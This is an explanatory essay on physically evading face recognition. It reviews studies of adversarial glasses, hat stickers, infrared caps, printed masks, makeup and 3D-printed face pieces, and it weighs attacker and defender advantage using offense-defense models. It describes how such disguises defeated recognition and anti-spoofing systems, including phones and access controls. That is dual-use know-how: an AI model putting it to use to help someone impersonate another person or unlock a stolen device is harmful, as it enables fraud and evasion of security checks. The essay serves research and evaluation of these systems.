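# Evading Face Recognition in the Physical World: Does the Contest Favor Attackers or Defenders?

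## How face recognition works and what it means to evade it

Face recognition software identifies a person, or confirms their identity, from an image of the face. Research on it began in the 1960s, when operators marked the positions of eyes and hairlines on photographs and a computer compared the distances between them. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from many example images, now do this work without an operator. People encounter face recognition when they unlock a phone, approve a payment, cross a border or walk past a police camera.

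Physical evasion means changing what the camera captures, rather than the image file, so that a recognition system gives the wrong answer. The change may be a pair of glasses, a hat, a sticker, makeup or light falling on the face. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), an early landmark in the study of disguises designed against neural networks, tested printed eyeglass frames. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gathered 40 papers published since then.

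In this literature, an attacker is anyone who tries to make the system fail, whether a thief holding a stolen phone or a protester who does not want the police to log her presence. The defender is usually whoever builds or runs the system and wants it to work, whether a bank protecting its customers or a government watching its critics. Calling someone an attacker implies no moral judgment. As *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out, a recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Researchers often make a moral judgment anyway. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the impact statements in 88 papers on attacks and defenses from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 38 that treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, and 8 that rejected the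 idea. Privacy researchers sometimes swap the labels. *AuraMask* (2026), which describes photo filters that disrupt recognition, lists that disruption as its "Defense Goal".

### From camera to decision

Nearly every modern system captures an image, finds the face in it, aligns the face, converts it to a list of numbers, compares that list with a stored one and decides whether the two match. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of the technology, describes how little of the image the system keeps. A frame from a surveillance camera holds about 2 million pixel values. A detector, usually a neural network itself, draws a box around each face and marks a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The system discards everything outside the box. If the detector finds no face, the system makes no comparison and the person goes unrecognized.

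Alignment rotates and scales the face so that its landmarks fall in standard positions, often in a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, cite a gain in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% when the designers of FaceNet, an influential recognition model, added this step, which removed about two thirds of the errors. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on encrypted face recognition, cites research attributing up to 42% of overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment. These shares must depend heavily on the photographs, since a face is much easier to detect in a passport picture than on a crowded street.

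Another network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, often 512. No single number stands for a simple feature such as the width of the nose. During training, the network learns to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. FaceNet was trained on triplets, each with two images of one person and one of somebody else. It was penalized whenever the distance between the two people's embeddings did not exceed the distance between the matching pair by a set margin. ArcFace, a widely used later method, sets the margin as an angle. Because the network learns to measure faces in general, an operator can enroll a new person just by storing one more embedding. In *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system that uses ArcFace, each embedding takes about 2 kilobytes of memory.

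Many systems compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. If x is the embedding from the camera and y the stored one, the similarity score is

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two numbers in place of 512, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

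The system declares a match when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. *City Sentinel* uses a threshold of 0.35, chosen by experiment. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, also uses ArcFace embeddings and cosine similarity, but its threshold is 0.72. At that setting, on 200 test pairs, 93% of the matches it declared were correct, but it missed 19% of the true matches even though no one was trying to evade it. A score of 0.5 would count as a match in *City Sentinel* but not in *Drishti*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by Britain's measurement institute of the search software in the Police National Database, warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. Readers can therefore learn little from a similarity score in an attack paper without knowing the model and its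 threshold.

### What the threshold trades away

Suppose a system compares ten pairs of face images. Five pairs show the same person and score 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.47. The other five show different people and score 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08. The two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold classifies every pair correctly.

The example also includes two attackers. Ana normally scores 0.74 against her own stored photograph and wants to stop matching it. Ben normally scores 0.20 against the owner of a phone and wants to match them.

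| Threshold | True pairs missed (of 5) | False matches (of 5) | Drop Ana needs | Rise Ben needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 0.34 | more than 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | more than 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | more than 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 | 0.04 | more than 0.50 |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so it makes impersonation harder for Ben and dodging easier for Ana. Lowering it does the reverse. To make both harder, the defender needs a better model that pushes the two groups of scores farther apart.

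### One-to-one and one-to-many

How much each kind of error matters to an operator depends on the task. Verification is a one-to-one check in which a person claims an identity and the system compares their face only with the stored image for that identity. Face unlock on a phone works this way. Identification is a one-to-many search of a collection, such as a police watchlist, for anyone who resembles the person on camera.

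Each photograph added to the collection creates another chance of a false match. If a single comparison gives a false match with probability p, a search of N photographs gives at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. When that probability is small, it is close to N × p, so a collection ten times as large produces about ten times as many false alerts.

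The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports how the match threshold affects correct recognitions and false alerts. In 2022, 401 recruited participants walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, giving nearly 4,000 opportunities to recognize them. The laboratory later ran the video through the Corsight software against a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. As it raised the threshold from 45 to 63 on the product's own scale, correct recognitions fell from 93.8% to 83.1% and false alerts fell from 1.20% to zero. At 55, a setting that some police deployments have used, the correct recognition rate was 89.3% and the false-alert rate was 0.17%, or roughly one false match per hundred million comparisons. The 0.17% figure is uncertain because it is based on seven alerts involving three people.

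Rates this low still matter on a busy street. On one of the Oxford Street days, about 38,000 people passed the cameras in eight hours. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects one false alert per 830 passers-by at threshold 45, or about 46 that day, and one per 5,700 at threshold 55, or about 7. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns users and vendors against pushing the recognition rate so high that the false alerts become unmanageable. Large crowds and long watchlists therefore push operators toward strict thresholds, which help a person trying to dodge.

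Searches of stored photographs work differently, because the software can return a ranked list for an officer to review. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the national database software, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced false positives from 32.6% of searches to none, but it also reduced correct matches from 99.8% to 91.9%. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, so that is close to a best case. To stay off such a list, a dodger needs her photograph to rank below those of enough strangers, so a low score alone does not help her.

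### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, means not being recognized as oneself, which is what the protester needs. Impersonation means being recognized as a particular other person, as the phone thief must be. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier because any wrong answer counts as success.

A disguise that succeeds at impersonation also succeeds at dodging if the system assigns every face exactly one name from a fixed roster. If the system instead compares scores with a threshold, the disguise may fail to dodge, because one image can match two people. At a threshold of 0.60, a disguised face might score 0.62 against the target and 0.65 against the wearer's own photograph. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that most altered images that achieved impersonation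 on a model their makers could not inspect still matched the attacker. Wang and colleagues remark that methods for impersonation can generally dodge too. The two claims are compatible, because a researcher can aim one method at either goal, while a single finished disguise may achieve only one of them. A thief unlocking a stolen phone does not need to dodge, because the phone holds only its owner's face, but a person who presents somebody else's passport at a gate that also searches a watchlist may need to, because the watchlist could include their own photograph.

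### What gets lost between the design and the camera

A digital attack changes pixels after the camera has made the image. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most research on protecting privacy from face recognition concerns these attacks, such as small changes to a photograph that make the face harder to recognize. They don't help someone who walks past a camera and has no access to its footage. Sharif and colleagues note that such a person may control only her appearance, not how the scene is converted into an image.

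Wang and colleagues describe a physical attack as a conversion from virtual to real and back to virtual, with losses at each step. On a screen, a design has exact colors in exact places. A printer reproduces only some of those colors and softens fine detail, and paper and silk hold ink differently. A projector's flicker affects what the camera records. The object then sits on a curved, moving face. When the head turns, part of the pattern narrows or disappears from view. Sun and shade change its colors, distance reduces the number of pixels it covers, and movement blurs it. The sensor adds noise, and alignment squeezes or stretches the remaining pattern into the standard square.

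Each of these changes affects the score. If Ben's design raises his score to 0.63 on a computer but the score drops by 0.05 when a camera captures it, he ends up at 0.58 and fails at a threshold of 0.60. A result on image files is therefore weak evidence of how a design will perform on a street. Bystanders and guards may also notice a strange object on a face, and many systems add presentation attack detection, a check that a live, undisguised face is in front of the camera.

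### What the attacker knows

Researchers also sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how changing the image would change the score. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is common, because companies seldom publish their parameters. Their argument is fair for proprietary products but less reassuring for a system like *City Sentinel*, which relies on InsightFace, an open-source toolkit that anyone can download and study.

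The term "black-box" covers very different situations. Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who can submit images to the system and observe its outputs. Kilany and Mahfouz use it for one who knows nothing about the model's details, prepares the attack on another model and hopes it also works on the target, a property called transfer. An attacker who can query a commercial service thousands of times is in a far better position than one who passes a police camera once and never learns the result, yet a paper may call both black-box.

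### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the result the attacker wanted, so it depends on what researchers count as an attempt. *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, took 20 photographs per person for each type of attack and counted a success if at least one of them fooled the system. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of working, that rule would yield a success rate of about 88%. The rule is reasonable for an impersonator who can keep trying, but not for a dodger, who appears in many frames of video and may be identified from a single good one.

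An attack's success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) describes a black-box test with two cameras in a mock surveillance setting. The system recognized participants in 47.57% of frames when they wore no makeup, 33.73% when they wore randomly chosen makeup, and 1.22% when they wore the designed makeup. Taken alone, the last figure would give the design a success rate of nearly 99%, but the fair measure is the fall from 33.73% to 1.22%, which is still large.

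A system that recognizes someone in nearly half the frames she appears in will probably recognize her at least once in a passage, meaning one walk past the camera. Even when results are counted by passage, though, systems miss people who are not trying to hide. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the Corsight software at threshold 55 recognized the recruits in 93.3% of passages on its best day, at Piccadilly Circus, and 84.2% on its worst, in Oxford Street. The weather in Oxford Street was bright that day, and several recruits wore sunhats and sunglasses. If a dodging attack were tested under those conditions, a disguise that did nothing would appear to succeed about 16% of the time.

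## Deciding what it means for one side to be favored

Calling one side favored can mean that it won the latest published round, that it needs fewer resources for each success, that its gains last longer, or that it wins in actual use. The makeup test in which recognition almost disappeared looks like a win for attackers, but it does not show what resources the disguise required, whether the software's maker could have trained the system a month later to recognize people wearing it, or whether anyone has used it to get past a real camera.

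These measures can disagree. If a pair of printed glasses fools every model tested in a new paper, attackers lead on published results. But if each wearer needs weeks of expert work and the phone maker can send a fix to every customer overnight, the phone maker leads on cost and durability. If thieves find it easier to trick owners into revealing their passcodes than to use the glasses, nobody wears them, and the phone maker has a perfect record against the glasses even though thieves still open its phones.

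Published results are the easiest evidence to collect, but a paper that proposes an attack or a defense usually ends with its own side ahead. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defenses for machine-learning models that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported.

Cost per success depends on how often an attacker can reuse a design. A design that costs $500 and works one time in ten costs $5,000 per success if each attempt needs a new one, but $50 per success if a gang can use the same one a hundred times. The cost also depends on the alternatives. Gilmer and colleagues observe that subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car takes far more skill than knocking the sign over. They also expect an attacker who must get past a guard as well as the software to prefer a disguise that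 fools both over glasses that fool only the software. The price of the most ingenious attack may therefore be a poor estimate of what a determined person would have to spend.

Actual use of evasion is the hardest to observe, because a person who dodges a camera leaves no entry in the operator's log. Theft from a bank account is easier to detect because the owner complains.

### A balance borrowed from the study of war

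Scholars of war have studied the cost question for decades under the name "offense-defense balance", meaning the ease of attacking compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), he separated two parts of it: how much an investment in attack achieves compared with an investment in defense, and how much a side gains by moving first.

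Two decades later, critics complained that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* responded in 1998 by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the defender has the easier task. The paper treated the advantage of moving first separately.

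This definition fits a battle that the attacker either wins or loses, with a known price for winning. Evasion is a matter of probabilities, so Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a more suitable version. They begin with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They then choose a level of success, S*, and calculate

ratio for success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

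A larger ratio means an easier attack. If a bank has spent $1 million on its face check and an attacker needs $10,000 to reach a 50% chance of passing it, the ratio is 100. The same bank could have a ratio of only 5 for a 90% chance, because raising the chance of success that far may be expensive. A companion measure is the attacker's chance of success at a fixed ratio of spending, such as when both sides spend the same.

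### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Both measures can change with the scale of the contest even if the two sides raise their spending in step. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a model of software flaws. A system has N flaws, and each side finds a random selection whose size grows with its effort. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of usable flaws is

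A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average | Effort the attacker needs to expect one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no amount is enough |

When both sides put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. The defender has found nearly all the flaws once effort is high. Increasing effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

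Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. The defender must be able to stop attacks at any point it fully covers, and with enough money it must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of spending, it must leave a gap that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attacker's overall success must depend on finding at least one gap.

A phone comes closer to meeting these conditions than a street camera does. Its maker chooses the camera and sensors, expects a face at arm's length and limits the number of tries, which leaves fewer situations to cover. A street camera has to work whatever passers-by wear, in any weather and at any angle, and it isn't clear that spending more money would cover every situation.

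When the defender cannot cover everything, growth on both sides may keep helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship under missile attack, in which every interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many attacking missiles get through. Similarly, a check that misses 1% of masks lets through 10 of 1,000 attempts and 100 of 10,000, even if the operator pays for ten times as many checks.

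The flaw model covers a single round in which both sides spend everything at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they did not explore this in depth. The model also assumes that defenders spend. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organizations spend little on security and update slowly. They cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Similarly, a shop whose cameras run a five-year-old recognition model does not benefit from a better one until it installs it.

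### What one more unit of effort achieves

A defender deciding whether to spend more needs to know what the next unit of effort will do. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, a mathematical model of cyberattacks, defines an arms race ratio for this purpose. Let q be the probability that an attack succeeds, a the attacker's investment and d the defender's. Then

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

R is the rise in q from a little more investment by the attacker, divided by the fall in q from a little more investment by the defender. If R is above 1, the attacker's next unit of investment changes q more than the defender's does, and if R is below 1, the reverse is true.

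In this model the attacker's investment makes attacks more potent and also wears down whatever defenses are in place. In face recognition, wearing down a defense might mean learning how a deployed mask detector works and designing around it. The more defense there is, the more an attacker gains by undermining it, so R rises with the defender's own investment. At the point where the attacker has not yet invested, and with a form of erosion that Bono uses for illustration, the formula reduces to

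R = R₀ + (α + β) × d

R₀ is the ratio before either side invests, α is how quickly investment strengthens attacks, and β is how quickly it weakens defenses.

Suppose R₀ is 0.5, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and an attack initially succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose also that the first unit of defense doubles the weight of defense in the model. That unit makes the defender safer by cutting the attack's chance of success to about 11%. It also raises R from 0.5 to 1.25, which seems to turn the contest in the attacker's favor because the attacker's next move would now count for more than the defender's.

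Bono therefore calls R a local diagnostic, meaning that it describes one point in the contest and does not predict the winner. R also leaves out prices. If a unit of defense costs a tenth as much as a unit of attack, defense can still be better value when R is 2. To estimate R for a face recognition system, experiments would have to record how much work each side put in as well as how often the attack succeeded.

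### Who must commit first

Jervis's other question, about moving first, matters at least as much in face recognition. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes reactive from proactive arms races. In a reactive race, the attacker studies the system and finds a way around it, then the designer studies the attack and builds a countermeasure. In a proactive race, before releasing the system, the designer lists likely threats, simulates them, fixes what fails and repeats the process.

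Email spam is an example of a reactive race. Each fix came only after a new kind of spam had reached people's inboxes. Filters learned to spot suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them and added harmless ones. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside images. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in pictures and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and researchers trained new filters on the images' visual features.

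*SoK* (2024), a framework for studying what attackers know, treats the order of play and whether the game repeats as key to understanding such contests in practice. Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order matters. If the attacker goes first, with a method that does not depend on the defender's model, the method produces a recognizable stream of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can shape each input around the finished model, and the defender has no fixed pattern to learn.

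The distinction also explains why the same defense can deserve both good and bad evaluations. A detector that a well-informed attacker can beat is a poor proactive defense, but it may still catch everyone who copies a design published last year.

In physical evasion, the defender usually goes first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, say that evasion favors the attacker because the defender has to settle on a defense, which the attacker can then adapt to. They contrast evasion with tools such as Fawkes, which alter photographs before people post them online. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the person who posted it can no longer change that copy, but the company can keep changing its model.

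Moving second helps attackers only if they can learn something about the system. A thief holding a phone sees at once whether it has unlocked, but a protester walking past a police camera gets little feedback to adapt to.

Stored video can also reverse the order of moves. A disguise has to beat only the model in use that day if the operator deletes the footage that night, but if the operator keeps it for five years, the disguise has to withstand every model released in that time, just as a copied photograph does. Later models matter less to an impersonator who has already emptied a bank account, because they might help investigators identify the thief but cannot undo the transfer.

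### One success or no failures

How often an attack must succeed, like the order of moves, depends on the attacker's goal. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of an intruder at a secure building who must get the system to mistake them for someone with access. The intruder has to fool the system only once, whereas a dodger has to succeed at every camera.

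Suppose Ben is trying to unlock someone else's phone, which allows five tries, and he has a 10% chance on each. If the tries are independent, meaning that one failure does not change his chance on the next, he fails all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. He therefore succeeds at least once about 41% of the time.

Ana wants to cross a city center without any camera recognizing her. Her route passes ten cameras, and she evades each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Her chance of evading all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

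| Tries or cameras | Ben succeeds at least once | Ana dodges every camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% |
| 20 | 88% | 1% |

Ana's disguise is eight times as likely as Ben's to work on a single attempt, but by the fifth attempt Ben is ahead. A paper that reported only the success rate per attempt would rank the two attacks in the wrong order for anyone defending a phone that allows five tries or a street with ten cameras.

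*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found both patterns in scholars' arguments about cyberattacks. A common argument is that defenders have the advantage because attackers must get through every layer of protection, and another is that attackers have it because they need only one success. Each argument holds for some attacks. Here, Ana must get through every layer, while Ben needs to succeed only once.

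These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. If Ben's five tries all depend on whether his disguise suits that phone's model, they may all succeed or fail together, and his chance stays at 10%. If Ana's ten cameras run the same software under the same conditions, her chance could be as high as 80%. Real cases probably fall between full independence and these extremes. Suppose half of all disguises like Ana's dodge each camera 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the chance that a randomly chosen disguise gets past all ten cameras rises from 11% to about 31%.

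A defender can change these odds without improving the recognition model. Cutting Ben's tries from five to two reduces his chance from 41% to 19%. To hold him to 5% over five tries, the phone would have to limit his chance on each try to about 1%. Adding cameras works against Ana, who would need to dodge each one about 93% of the time to have an even chance of getting past ten. But extra cameras also scan more faces, which leads to more false alerts.

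More places to defend can also help an impersonator. If Ben can try any of ten bank branches, he needs only one to accept him. In Bono's model, when a defender splits a fixed monitoring capacity among separate points of attack and shares no information between them, the initial value of R grows in proportion to the number of points. If every point benefits fully from what is detected at the others, the number of points has no effect on that value. This is a reason for a bank to tell all its branches at once when one of them detects a mask.

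How much Ana's 11% matters depends on what she wants. If the police will stop her at the first match, being recognized once is a complete failure. If she only wants to keep someone from reconstructing her whole route, she may accept being recognized two times in ten, as she is on average with her disguise.

### Whether an overall answer is worth having

Success can be measured in so many ways that asking which side is favored may not be useful at all. Lohn thinks that defining a single offense-defense balance for cyber conflict is "probably not feasible or even desirable". The term can refer to the danger of war, the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, the influence an aggressor gains or the inconvenience security imposes on everyone. Even the money is hard to measure, since estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million.

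Lohn also makes the practical point that defenders want to shift the balance their way whichever side is ahead today, so he prefers to ask how a new technology will move it. That is reasonable for a security team that already has a system to protect. But a bank deciding whether to let customers open accounts with a selfie also needs to know how secure the system is now, because a system can improve every year and still be too weak to use.

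One way to answer the objection is to follow Garfinkel and Dafoe, who prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. On this view, "Does face recognition favor attackers?" has no single answer, because Ana and Ben would need different ones. More specific questions do have answers, such as "Can a thief with five tries unlock this model of phone more than 1% of the time, for less than the phone is worth?" or "Can a person with no access to the software walk past these ten cameras without a match more than half the time?" Laboratory tests could largely answer the first. Forecasts for particular deployments need questions this specific, and each needs a date, since the next software update may change the result.

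Lohn's objection still applies to combining the answers. For example, a thousand secure phones and one street where anybody can dodge the cameras do not average out to a mild advantage for defenders. How much each case should count depends on how many people it affects and what they could lose. Weighing those factors is partly a value judgment, so it can't be done from attack success rates alone.

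## Reading the published attacks, 2016 to 2026

A paper on a new attack usually leads with one impressive percentage. Its significance depends on who wore the disguise, which model was tested, how the wearer moved and which attempts the researchers counted. Most of the well-documented tests date from before 2025 and show how older models failed, but they are still the best material for learning to judge a new result.

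### Printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues tested their 2016 glasses on three of the paper's four authors, each wearing printed frames made for their own face. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The team attacked two networks that it had made by retraining a published face network, one to recognize ten people and the other 143, and it had white-box access to both. When the wearers tried to dodge recognition, the networks misidentified them in 80% to 100% of the pictures. Attempts to impersonate a randomly chosen person succeeded in 16% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the wearer and the target.

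These networks always picked a name from a fixed list, so a dodge succeeded whenever any other name ranked first. An operator can instead set a confidence threshold and reject answers that fall below it. When the researchers did this, two of their six pairings of wearer and target still succeeded in every picture, one in 75%, one in 48%, and two in none. Without the threshold, those last two had worked in about one picture in six, a rate that would let an attacker with five independent tries get in about 58% of the time.

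A stricter threshold would have made those networks reject many more genuine matches, however. The threshold chosen for the larger network accepted 92% of genuine matches and 0.4% of false ones. Eliminating all false acceptances would have cut genuine ones to 41%. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the newer Corsight software still made 83% of the possible correct recognitions at a setting that produced no false alerts. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that the 2016 targets were weak.

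In the 2016 paper, one author's first dodging design failed in every picture against the ten-person network, and the 80% figure comes from a second, more noticeable design. The paper also reports successful impersonation on Face++, a commercial service, in all four pairings tried. For that test, the researchers trained the service on the same ten people and edited image files instead of printing the glasses, so the result does not show that printed glasses fooled a commercial system.

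Wang and colleagues write that the 2016 glasses were not effective against state-of-the-art models. They cite *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019), which had already described the networks the glasses fooled as "previous generation" models.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues returned to glasses in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), with a new way of designing them and a harder test. The same three authors turned their heads in all directions while a camera filmed them from a fixed distance. The team attacked four networks of two types, VGG and OpenFace, again with white-box access, and scored about 75 video frames per attack. On average, wearers of the new glasses dodged recognition in 97% of frames and impersonated the target in 70%.

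The researchers also made glasses by the 2016 method, which dodged in 67% of frames and impersonated in 31% in the new test. This is the closest thing to a replication among the studies discussed here, and the effect was weaker than in the 2016 paper, where the six dodging results average about 96%. In the new test, which had more head movement and partly different networks, one of the same three wearers did not dodge in any frame on three of the four networks.

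The 70% average for impersonation also needs correcting, because the researchers replaced targets that proved too difficult with others drawn at random. They report trying 22 targets to get the 12 results behind the average. If the ten abandoned targets count as complete failures, average success falls to about 37%. For four of the other 12, the network never identified the attacker as the target with high confidence in any frame.

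Brightness mattered less than head angle. In light ranging from a dim corridor to a bright shop, dodging with the new glasses still succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. On the VGG networks, turning or tilting the head by ten degrees roughly halved the odds of success. OpenFace showed a different pattern, so one model's results for head angle are of little use in predicting another's.

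Sharif and colleagues also measured how odd the glasses looked, which few attack papers do. They showed 301 people online a mixture of ordinary and attack patterns, all on frames of the same shape. Participants marked 61% of the ordinary patterns as real, 45% of those used in the new physical attacks and 34% of those made for physical attacks by the 2016 method. The new patterns were clearly more convincing than the 2016 ones, but participants saw only flat pictures of frames. A guard looking at the wearer might be more suspicious or might not notice the frames.

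### Hats, caps and masks

Komkov and Petiushko used a sticker on a hat to attack a stronger target, an openly available version of ArcFace to which they had white-box access. They made a sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36 and photographed them full-face in even light. Four of the ten also posed at other angles and in other light. For the baseline, the researchers photographed the same people wearing a hat without the designed sticker, so their figures separate the effect of the design from that of the hat.

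In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity score between the wearer and their own stored image by more than 0.5. With the sticker on, the score was below 0.2 for nine of the ten wearers. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with.

Komkov and Petiushko deliberately reported similarity scores rather than a success rate. They point out that the threshold for ArcFace can range from 0.328 to 0.823 in one standard test, depending on how many false matches the operator tolerates. A score below 0.2 is not a match at any threshold in that range. Readers can compare the scores with the threshold of the system they care about, which they can't do when a paper reports only that an attack worked 90% of the time.

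In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) used a cap that lit the wearer's face with infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record. In the dodging test, one experimenter turned his head in front of a camera for five seconds. The software that detects and aligns faces found none in any frame, and the paper reports a 100% success rate. That figure comes from one person and one clip, and it measures only evasion of this detection software, because the recognition model never received a face to compare. A different detector might have found the face.

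The impersonation test used a 2017 version of FaceNet. FaceNet measures distance instead of similarity, so two faces match when their distance is below the threshold, here 1.242. The researchers drew four targets from people whose distance from the experimenter was between 1.242 and 1.4, so they were near matches before he switched on any lights. He then had up to ten minutes per target to adjust the lights while a screen showed him the current distance. All four attempts ended below the threshold, but he would not have the ten minutes or the readout at a border gate.

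The abstract's success rate of "over 70%" comes from a simulation in which the researchers altered photographs of three volunteers to resemble people in a public collection. They found a workable design for 73% to 76% of the closest pairs, about 47% of the middle group and 14% to 19% of the most distant group. They did not test pairs that were farther apart. The designs reduced the distance by about 0.23 on average, so a pair that starts at 1.40 would end at 1.17, which is a match at a threshold of 1.242 but not at a stricter one of 1.10.

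Zhou and colleagues kept the number of volunteers small for medical reasons. They estimated that the infrared light on the skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight, and the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. Wang and colleagues note that many cameras now have filters that block infrared.

The best-designed of these older tests used a face mask. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) printed one pattern on fabric for everyone to wear, whereas the glasses and hat stickers had to be made for each person. They studied nine openly available networks of three kinds, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace. In a physical test simulating CCTV surveillance, the system identified 3.34% of people wearing the mask, compared with at least 83.34% in every other mask tested. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, reports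 that 15 men and 15 women took part, so the system identified one of the 30 people in the designed mask and at least 25 in each of the others.

The comparison masks make this result persuasive. They included a standard disposable mask, one with random colors, and others printed with the lower half of a man's or a woman's face. If covering the mouth and nose or wearing any busy pattern had been enough to defeat the system, these masks would have worked too.

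Ordinary masks made evasion easier. In tests on image files, a plain blue mask lowered the average similarity on one ArcFace network from 0.732 to 0.399 when the stored profile came from bare faces. When the profile also included masked images, the score with the blue mask was 0.547. The printed pattern therefore started from a match that the mask had already weakened, especially if the operator had stored only bare faces.

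### Makeup and printed pieces

The makeup test in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, in which recognition fell to 1.22% of frames from 33.73% with random makeup, is one of the few black-box tests on a fair number of people. Results for individual participants show how much the averages hide:

- Participant 17 was recognizable in 74% of frames without makeup, 64% with random makeup and 2.5% with the designed makeup.
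- For participant 18, the figures were 21%, 12% and zero.
- For participant 19, they were 66%, 55% and zero.

The makeup helped participants 17 and 19 far more than participant 18, whom the system already missed in four out of five frames. Counting only the final misses would make the makeup look almost equally effective for all three. Wang and colleagues add that a makeup artist applied the designs by hand, so the result also depends on a skill most people lack. The study covered only dodging.

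The physical tests described so far all involved research models or software that anyone can download. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) introduced *AT3D*, in which attackers wore 3D-printed pieces on their faces to attack products. The targets included three commercial recognition services, four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phones and two automated access control systems. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity from cameras, that in physical tests the pieces got past the four anti-spoofing services, both phones and both access control systems.

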